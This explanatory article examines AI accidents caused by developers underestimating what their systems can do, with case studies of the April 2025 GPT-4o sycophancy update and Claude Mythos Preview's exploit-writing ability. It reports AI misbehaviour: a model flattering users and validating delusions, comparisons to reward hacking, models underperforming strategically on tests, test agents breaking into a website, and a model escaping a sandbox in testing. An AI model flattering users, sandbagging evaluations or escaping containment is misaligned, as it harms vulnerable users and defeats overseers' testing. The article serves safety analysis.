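# AI accidents caused by developers underestimating what their systems can do

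## What it means to underestimate a system's capability

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how to guard a system before they know everything it can do. They test it, estimate its abilities and choose protections to match, such as filters on its answers, limits on who may use it and barriers around the computers it runs on. Capability underestimation happens when that estimate is too low. Capability here means what a system can do when a person or circumstance prompts it, whether or not it usually does so. The error matters because it can cause an accident even when no one intends harm.

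In a 2022 case, developers underestimated what their system could do, but no accident followed. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, had built software that designs candidate medicines. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company for a talk on how people could misuse such software. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues reported in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022) that the software took under six hours to propose 40,000 molecules it predicted to be highly toxic, including known chemical warfare agents. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote of this kind of misuse. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational cancer research, the work showed how easily someone could redirect a medical tool,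 but left open how toxic the proposed molecules really were.

The researchers knew that their models could predict toxicity, but they had never assessed the software as a source of poisons, so they had not guarded against that use. Once they recognized the danger, they withheld details from the published article, and Ekins later recommended waiting lists and controlled access for software of this kind. Sam Weiss Evans (2022), in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, was less reassured, because the researchers meant well but learned of the problem only through a lucky invitation, after the product existed. More broadly, Evans objected that security rules concentrate on lists of known threats, so new ones are most likely to appear where nobody is looking.

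### Misuse, misalignment and the opposite mistake

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, distinguishes accidents from misuse and misalignment. In misuse, people cause harm deliberately. In misalignment, AI systems "knowingly act against developer intent". Accidents happen when people or systems cause harm without realising the consequences, even though the developers meant well and followed reasonable safety practices. It is hard to check whether a machine acts knowingly, so a more usable definition of misalignment is that a system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not want.

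A single event can involve misuse, misalignment and underestimation, because the terms describe different things. Misuse concerns a person's intention, misalignment a system's aims or methods, and underestimation a developer's belief about what the system can do. If a thief had copied the drug company's software to design a poison, the thief would have misused it, and the company would still have underestimated it. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Classifying the break-in as misalignment does not show what OpenAI had believed the agents could do.

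People also often blur the distinction between ability and propensity, the tendency to use an ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI might fail, takes this distinction from earlier work on testing for dangerous capabilities. A developer may know that an agent can delete a company's database but wrongly believe that it won't. That developer has misjudged the agent's behaviour, and better testing of its abilities would not have corrected the mistake.

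The reverse error, overestimating a system, means trusting it with a task it cannot do reliably. A lawyer who files a chatbot's invented precedents has overestimated the chatbot. An overestimated system needs less responsibility, while an underestimated one needs stronger protections. Both errors can result from the same flaws in testing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists narrow testing, test material that leaked into the training data, and differences between the test and real use. These flaws can make a system look more capable than it is in practice or leave relevant behaviour unexamined, but they don't prove that it has a hidden dangerous capability.

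### A simple model

Suppose, unrealistically, that a single number could measure how capable a system is in some dangerous direction, such as breaking into computers. Call the true level C and the level that the developer believes B. The developer chooses safeguards that can hold a system of level B, plus some margin M for error. An accident becomes possible when

C > B + M

or, rearranged, when the size of the underestimate, C − B, is larger than the margin.

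Even in this toy version, an underestimate alone does no damage. A developer whose B is far too low but who leaves a generous margin may be safer than one whose B is nearly right but who leaves none. A negative M describes a developer who knows what the system can do and guards for less, which is recklessness or a gamble that better information wouldn't fix. The inequality only makes an accident possible. A user, an attacker, chance circumstances or the system's own conduct still has to bring the capability out.

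Safety engineers have reached a similar picture by a different route. System-Theoretic Process Analysis treats safety as a problem of control. The controller acts on an internal picture of the thing it controls, which *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes as a "process model". B is one entry in that model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to advanced AI and includes, among its hazards, safeguards that do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. It requires safeguards to match or exceed those capabilities at all times. No developer can know that they have met this requirement as written, because they can only estimate C. A companion requirement is more practical. If the model exceeds what its safeguards can hold, the surrounding system must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict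 the model to what they can cover. This adds time, which the inequality leaves out, because a developer with a wrong B can still avoid an accident if something corrects the error early enough.

A single number is a poor measure of a model's capability, because capability has many dimensions and depends on the model's tools, its permissions and the other software it works with. A developer can correctly judge what a model can do in a chat window and still badly underestimate what it can do with a web browser and a set of passwords.

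*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for rules on the most advanced models, used the name "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" for the worry that a model may acquire a dangerous ability nobody predicted or noticed, either during development or after release. Its developer may therefore not know all the harms that need guarding against.

### Errors about now and errors about later

A measurement error is a wrong belief about what an existing system can do. A forecast error is a wrong belief about what future systems will be able to do, or when.

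Measurement goes wrong largely because of elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing time and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. When testers put less effort into elicitation, the model does less. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by the AI testing organisation METR in which changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version on certain tasks where models act as agents.

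A test result shows only the minimum a system can do. At least one developer acknowledges this in its safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), on the governance of AI for cyberattack, concludes that a provider cannot carry the whole duty of care alone if it cannot put an upper limit on what others will get out of a model, but that it does owe them a statement of what it tested and how. The paper also notes that models can underperform strategically on tests meant to characterise them. The typical measurement error, then, may occur with a sound test, when the developer builds safeguards as though the minimum it measured were the maximum.

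Forecast errors do their damage more slowly. Some safeguards take a year to build and some laws take longer, so people have to predict what future systems will be able to do. If the prediction is too low, a developer who tests the new system properly when it arrives can still find the error and delay the release. The error then causes delay and expense, but it leads to an accident only if the tests also miss the capability or the developer goes ahead anyway.

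### Three questions to ask of an incident

To say that underestimation caused an event, and wasn't just somewhere in the vicinity, takes a yes to each of these:

1. Did the developers hold a lower estimate beforehand, as shown by records or by the safeguards they chose?
2. Did the harm require the true capability, the part above their estimate?
3. Would a correct estimate have changed what they did?

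A developer's records are better evidence of how capable it thought its system was than its safeguards are. Weak safeguards may reflect a low estimate, but they may also reflect a tight budget, a deadline or carelessness. Weak safeguards against one danger are most informative when the developer guarded strongly against others.

The second question excludes accidents that the developer's underestimate did not cause. For example, a company might think its agent can only write simple scripts, when it can also find new security holes. If the agent then wipes a disk with a one-line command, the underestimate made no difference, because an agent that could only write simple scripts could have done the same thing.

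The third question is the hardest to answer because it is about something that didn't happen. Sometimes there is still good evidence, such as a written promise to add protections at a given level of ability, or what the developer did on learning the truth. If the developer carried on as before, the low estimate probably wasn't the problem.

Answering yes to all three questions shows only that underestimation was a contributing cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) traces incidents to choices in design and development, to the context an agent works in (including its tools), and to the agent's own errors, which arise from the other two. Most real incidents will involve more than one of these. For example, an engineer might misconfigure a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems, and a model more capable than anyone thought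 might escape through the gap. The escape might not have happened if the engineer had configured the sandbox correctly or if the developers had judged the model's capability correctly. To call underestimation the sole cause, an investigator would have to show that everything else worked as intended and the harm still occurred. Few events are likely to meet this much stricter standard.

In the drug-discovery case, the answer to the first question is yes, by the researchers' own account, and the answer to the third is very probably yes. The second has no answer because no harm occurred. For counting purposes, an incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm, and a near miss is one in which it almost did. The researchers' experiment was neither, but it might fit the looser term "AI hazard", defined by the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many AI researchers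 use. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes the OECD's definition of a hazard as something that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

### Where existing classifications put it

The closest published concept to capability underestimation is in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which sorts large-scale risks into six types by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. Type 1 is harm for which no single institution is mainly responsible. Type 2 is an impact "bigger than expected", and Type 3 is an impact "worse than expected". Type 4 is willful indifference, and Types 5 and 6 are weaponisation by criminals and by states.

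Critch and Russell's Type 2 covers surprises about a system's impact, which can come from its capability, the scale of its use or how people respond to it. Two invented stories illustrate the category, and only the first involves underestimated capability. In that story, a company trains a text generator to produce hate speech so that it can build a better filter. The generator proves unexpectedly inventive, the collection leaks, and people start using its output as ready-made insults. The company misjudged what the system could produce, although the leak also required a security failure. In the second story, an advice chatbot passes a six-month trial, spreads until more than half of people in their twenties use it, and nudges whole groups of friends into quitting their jobs and courses together. The bot gives the same sort of advice that it gave in the trial. Its makers misjudged how popular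 it would become and how friends would reinforce one another, and no test of the bot's abilities would have revealed either.

Type 3 covers systems that were supposed to have a large effect and had a bad one. The example is an email assistant that learns from which of its suggestions people send. Anxious users send more of them, so the assistant gradually learns to make people anxious. That is misalignment by the definition above. It might also involve underestimation, if the company assumed that the software couldn't change its users' moods, but the taxonomy has no place to record such an assumption.

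Type 4 is useful for a different reason, as it shows when developers no longer count as "well-meaning". In its story, some employees raise concerns, but it never seems a convenient time to alter a profitable product. The people in charge have been warned, so the case would fail the third question. Types 5 and 6 sort an event by the attacker's intention, which leaves out the developer's earlier belief that the system was harmless. Real cases were awkward to classify even for the taxonomy's designers, who put Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose hateful output caused a public scandal, under Type 3 "or perhaps Type 5".

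The other main candidate is the causal taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The latest version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. It codes 1,480 of them by entity (whether a human or an AI system causes the risk), intent (whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal) and timing (whether the risk occurs before or after deployment), with an "other" category for each. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the taxonomy derives from an earlier one by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and the AI Incident Tracker now applies it to real events.

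In the classification scheme used by Slattery and colleagues, an accident caused by underestimation is easy to label "unintentional", but its other labels depend on which event the coder considers. A coder who looks at the decision to use weak safeguards will choose "human" and perhaps "pre-deployment", while one who looks at what the system did will choose "AI" and "post-deployment". Both choices are defensible. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to humans or to AI is a simplification, because many risks involve both, and they have not yet tested whether outside users can apply the categories consistently. The "unintentional" category is also broad, since it includes overestimation, ordinary malfunction and bad luck.

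Their second taxonomy, which sorts risks by type of harm, has an entry for AI "possessing dangerous capabilities" and another for "lack of capability or robustness". Many cases of overestimation fit reasonably well under the latter. The former describes the system but not what anyone believed about it, so it would group a dangerous capability that the developer measured correctly and guarded well with one that nobody noticed.

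The repository's percentages are also easy to misread. It codes 35% of risks as unintentional and 35% as intentional, and 42% as caused by AI and 38% by humans. These are shares of the risks described in earlier frameworks, not weighted by likelihood or severity, so they don't measure how often any kind of accident occurs. Measuring that requires incident databases, which have their own problems.

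### The objection from hindsight

The obvious objection to this category is that it fits every accident. Every accident surprises somebody, so once a system has done damage, a critic can always find something that its developers underestimated. The category would then not help explain why any particular accident happened.

There is good evidence that people who know how something turned out misjudge how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been. Some students also read which outcome had supposedly occurred, and for most of them it was a false one. Fischhoff reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) that these students rated the outcome they had read about as likelier than other students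 did in all 24 comparisons, and on average its odds roughly doubled. They were largely unaware of the effect. When Fischhoff asked others to answer as if they hadn't known the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have known.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight in a mock court case. A city could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator who would prevent a flood costing $1 million, so the precaution made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of 25 students who judged the matter in advance, 6 wanted the operator. Of 51 who heard nearly the same evidence after a flood, 29 held the city liable for not having hired one. The judge had warned roughly half of the second group about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no detectable difference, with 56% of them finding against the city compared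 with 58% of the rest. The participants were undergraduates who decided alone rather than deliberating as a jury, but professionals can make related errors too. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, asked 212 people about hospital incidents that were identical except for what happened to the patient. Average ratings of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 out of 5 when the patient came to little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. This small increase was smaller still, but present, among experts in patient safety.

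Hindsight can lower the count of underestimates as well as raise it. An observer to whom the danger now looks obvious may decide that the developers must have known, and call them reckless. The developers have an incentive to say that they had no idea, and even honest ones may misremember. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* separates distorted memory of one's own earlier judgment from the feelings that an outcome was inevitable and that it was foreseeable, and any of the three can appear without the others. Hindsight would have tempted the drug researchers to think they had foreseen the danger, so their confession is stronger evidence than most recollections.

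The reply to the objection is to require evidence from before the event, such as test reports, stated estimates, safety plans and the safeguards in place. Without that evidence, the answer to the first question is "unknown", and the event doesn't count as underestimation even if the label seems natural. This standard excludes many accidents, including those where the developer had written down the right estimate beforehand.

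An underestimate is also easier to confirm after an AI accident than after a flood or a war, because the model usually still exists. Testers can run it again, with more effort, and compare the result with what the developer wrote earlier, whereas nobody can rerun a winter to find out how likely a flood was. The testers still need to check that nobody has changed the model or its tools in the meantime. Because the comparison needs a written estimate, a company that publishes its estimates gives critics the means to prove them wrong, while one that writes nothing down will hardly ever appear among the confirmed cases.

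## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users (April 2025)

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The company then published two accounts of what went wrong, and reporters later interviewed dozens of its staff, so a good deal is known about what OpenAI tested beforehand and how it interpreted the results. But nearly all of this evidence dates from after the event, so hindsight may have influenced it.

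The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two post-mortems, OpenAI admitted that besides praising users excessively, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by playing to the quirks of the people who judge its answers instead of improving the answers. When one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, the chatbot saw potential in the plan, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their New York Times investigation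 drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

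### How training on approval produces flattery

To build a chat model, OpenAI takes a model that has learned to predict text, trains it further on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to prompts, OpenAI scores them using a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. Their relative weights affect how the final model behaves.

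The April update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. An agreeable answer then scores higher than an equally good blunt one, so training makes agreement more likely. After enough prompts, the model develops a general habit of agreeing.

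A small calculation shows how this can tip over. Suppose the total reward is

R = (1 − w)Q + wA

where Q is the score from all the other signals, A is the score from user approval and w is the weight on approval. Someone asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores Q = 0.8 and A = 0.5, while a flattering one scores Q = 0.6 and A = 0.9. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI's posts give no weights.) When w is zero, the candid answer wins easily. The two answers tie when w is one third, and above that the training favours flattery. Now suppose that engineers try out two changes, each of which adds 0.2 to w. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead. Together they bring w to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins.

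OpenAI said the update combined changes to the model's use of feedback, its memory and the freshness of its data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, though it called this an early assessment. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI had made the related point that it paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how an answer felt to read, and users don't go back to change it when the advice turns out badly. Winning approval without giving better answers is similar to, but milder than, reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score in a way its designers did not intend. Reward hacking also occurred in OpenAI's test incidents of July 2026.

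### What OpenAI checked before release

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | High scores, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Small user trials (A/B tests) | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users liked the model |
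| Expert testers | Hands-on impressions of how the model behaved | Some felt that it was slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI researchers were working on emotional reliance and mirroring, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The user trials had a deeper flaw because they judged the new model largely by whether people liked it, which is close to what the new reward signal had just trained it to achieve. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test even if its advice has become worse. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions and tested the best few on users, who preferred one that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. So user approval influenced the training, then the choice of candidate, then the launch. Of the four checks, expert testing was in the best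 position to catch flattery, because the testers could dislike an answer that a user would have enjoyed.

OpenAI considered holding back the update because some testers had a bad feeling about it, but its scores were good and the company launched it. A week later, OpenAI said the decision to launch was "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how much the testers said. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Overruling the testers would be more forgivable if they had expressed only a vague unease than if they had identified the problem.

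### A misaligned model and a misjudged effect

The flattery was misalignment, since OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

A sycophancy test might have caught the behaviour, but it would not have shown how strongly the behaviour could affect people. The capability OpenAI underestimated was influence, meaning a chatbot's ability to change what someone believes, feels or does. Unlike mathematical ability, influence is hard to measure by testing the model alone, because it depends on who is talking to the chatbot, for how long and about what. The update did not necessarily increase this capability. GPT-4o could presumably have flattered people before April if they had asked it to, but the update made flattery the default for hundreds of millions of users, some of whom were relying on the chatbot for guidance.

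OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which was "something we didn't see as much even a year ago". Such use had not been a primary focus. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and for its most advanced models OpenAI also checked for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. This suggests that OpenAI saw little danger in ordinary conversations. It did test answers to questions about suicide, but it seems to have thought less about vulnerable people who ask nothing alarming and get weeks of warm agreement.

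Strictly read, though, OpenAI's admission concerns how people used the product, not what the model could do to them. Critch and Russell's hypothetical advice chatbot had no hidden ability either; its makers misjudged how popular it would become. OpenAI may have underestimated both how many people would confide in ChatGPT and how strongly it would affect them. Only the second mistake would be underestimating the model's capabilities, and the evidence for it is less direct.

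### What is known about the effects on users

Some people came to serious harm while using ChatGPT in 2025, but it is hard to show that the April update harmed them, because it was live for only a few days and the trouble had started earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. But OpenAI's leaders had begun receiving strange emails in March from people who believed that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April, had also started discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary from the time, argued that the update had made an existing pattern of reinforced delusions much worse, but had no figures for how common the pattern was.

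The rollback did not end the flattery. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. If flattery harmed people, most of the harm probably came from the versions OpenAI kept in service, and the withdrawn update was an extreme but brief example.

OpenAI later measured how many of its users seemed to be in difficulty. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, has these estimates for the users active in a given week:

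- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent
- 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

With about 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. These figures date from after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August, so they don't measure the effects of the April update. They also include people who would have been unwell even if they had never used a chatbot. OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change such low rates considerably.

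Two research groups have studied people who say a chatbot harmed them. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports that a support group collected between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the affected people and the rest from family, partners and others who knew them. Clinicians found signs of delusional beliefs in 102 of the reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. ChatGPT featured in 68% of all reports. Only 86 reports gave a date for when the harm began, and most of these fell between April and September 2025. This timing is consistent with an effect of the flattering versions, and Morrin and colleagues mention the April update, but they point out that the timing may simply reflect growing use of chatbots. Because the survey opened in August 2025, it probably also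 attracted people whose harm was recent. Everyone in the sample had chosen to report harm, and nobody could verify the diagnoses, so the study can't show how common such harm is or what caused it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats, although the researchers could not tell which model nine of the people had used. They used another AI model to label the messages, and its labels agreed with human judgements 78% of the time on a sample of 560. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages (the paper also gives a figure of more than 80%). In 37.5% of their messages, they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm,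 which they did in 69 messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm about 10% of the time.

Those numbers help explain how flattery could feed a delusion, since a person with a grandiose idea kept hearing that the idea was momentous. But the study had no comparison group of people who chatted just as much and came to no harm, so we can't tell whether the harmed users received more flattery than others or were more affected by the same amount. Moore and colleagues also found that GPT-5 was still sycophantic, though they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o.

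Most pre-release tests look nothing like these logs. *DelusionEval (2026)*, a set of tests for chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, argues that collections of ordinary chats don't capture long conversations with vulnerable people. OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in *Helping people when they need it most*, where it listed its safeguards in long conversations among the things to improve. Even if OpenAI had run a sycophancy test in April 2025, one made up of single questions and answers could have revealed the flattery but missed most of its effect.

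### The lawsuits by US states

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and later that month New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company for a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas sued on 23 October, as Law360 and others reported (*Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

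The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and given dangerous medical advice. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says the main charge in the eight October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a "design feature" and alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous.

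These are allegations, not findings. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they don't amount to eight separate investigations. They also have political connections, though neither these nor the shared lawyers and text make the allegations false. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, is running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose business competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026).

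OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also told Levy (2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*) that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, though some could still be very heavy users. The reply is mostly about current protections, while the charge that OpenAI knew about a danger depends on what it believed earlier.

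If the states could prove that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter people, the April update would be neither misalignment nor underestimation, because the model would have done what OpenAI intended and OpenAI would have known the risk. OpenAI quickly rolled the update back, which is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but it chose to restore another sycophantic version, which somewhat supports the claim.

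### Ignorance or neglect

A milder version of the states' case doesn't assume bad intentions, only that OpenAI knew about the risk and neglected it. A researcher had described the danger of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic, a competing developer, had a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's own staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Given this history, it is hard to attribute the lack of a sycophancy test in April 2025 to ignorance rather than neglect.

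OpenAI knew less about how strongly flattery affects people than about models' tendency to flatter, but it did have some evidence. Around 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, grew alarmed that vulnerable people were trusting its technology through Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month to learn whether a more humanlike voice affected emotional well-being. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most fared worst. The researchers were surprised, which suggests a gap in what the company understood. Still, the result gave OpenAI a clue months before the update, although the study couldn't show whether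 heavy use made people worse or people who were already struggling used ChatGPT more.

The three-question test for underestimation gives an uneven result. Whether OpenAI held a low estimate beforehand gets a qualified yes. Some of its staff did not, but the people who ran the release process acted as though the model's influence on ordinary users was too minor to test for. The company's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for psychological distress. OpenAI's own statement that it had not expected so much personal use is weaker evidence, because surprise is easy for a company to admit. The statement is somewhat more credible because OpenAI made it months before Raine's parents sued, in the same post in which it admitted overruling its testers.

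If a chatbot helped talk someone into a delusion, it almost certainly had more influence than OpenAI had assumed. But nobody has shown that the April update did this, so it is unknown whether the harm from the update required more influence than OpenAI had assumed.

A correct estimate would probably have led OpenAI to stop this update, but it might not have stopped a less obviously flattering one that people liked. The company promised to treat personality and similar problems as reasons to stop a launch, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Clinicians recruited by OpenAI found 39% fewer undesirable responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. But OpenAI had gone back to the March version to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Also in October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the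 safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Underestimation plausibly contributed to the April release, along with the lack of a test for sycophancy and a decision to trust the update's popularity with users. It explains much less of what OpenAI did later. By 2 May 2025 the company had acknowledged the dangers in writing, including emotional over-reliance and risks to mental health, but it kept a version it knew was sycophantic as the default until August.

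## Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of testing before release

OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released its flattering update in April 2025. A year later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested Claude Mythos Preview for hacking ability and found a large jump before the model reached the public. The model was built for general use but turned out to be very good at breaking into software. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. Testing before release worked in this case, but other results from 2026 show how much a reasonable-looking test can miss.

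### What Anthropic expected and what it found

To break into a program, an attacker has to find a flaw in its code, called a vulnerability, and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. In March 2026 Anthropic thought that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could find vulnerabilities but hardly ever exploit them, and wrote that the model was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". This was good news for defenders, who need to find and fix flaws but rarely need to exploit them.

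A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) quoted that sentence to show how fast the models had improved. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 had tried several hundred times to write exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox web browser, and had succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partway to taking control another 29 times.

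A broader test covered about a thousand open-source projects. Each model attacked them from roughly 7,000 entry points, and the researchers graded the worst crash on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, a complete takeover of the program. Opus 4.6 caused a few hundred crashes at the two lowest tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest tiers and took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

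Anthropic had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at patching flaws. Developers therefore can't assume a model lacks a dangerous ability just because they didn't try to teach it.

It is less clear whether Anthropic had underestimated anything. The March sentence described Opus 4.6, not its successor, and the word "currently" allowed for change. If the company expected the next model to be similarly weak at exploits, its forecast was wrong, but testing corrected the error in time. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the abilities had "emerged very quickly", which suggests surprise but does not show that Anthropic had written a forecast that proved too low.

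Anthropic then offered Mythos Preview to people who maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could start fixing flaws before similar models became widely available. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later confirmed in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at writing exploits was one of the main reasons Anthropic avoided a general release. The higher estimate of the model's abilities therefore led to stronger safeguards. If Anthropic had assumed that Mythos Preview was as poor at writing exploits as Opus 4.6, it would have lacked one of its main reasons for caution.

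Anthropic also benefits commercially if people believe its models are powerful. Outsiders could not check most of its claims at the time, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. The claims did have some outside support. Professional security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The research group Epoch AI compared results on about fifteen hacking benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in writing exploits.

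Anthropic also tested containment. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that researchers told an early version of the model to try to escape a sandbox, and that it succeeded. Anthropic's staff were meanwhile using the model widely, often with less supervision than they had given earlier models, so tests done before release may still come after a model is in use.

### Too little computing time

The jump from 2 exploits to 181 was hard to miss, but smaller ones are easier to overlook because testers rarely bring out everything a model can do. A common reason is that they stop the model too soon.

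Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model may use in one attempt. This keeps tests cheap and comparable. The limit did little harm while models got stuck early regardless, but that changed with models released from November 2025 onwards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to study the effect of higher limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made good use of limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

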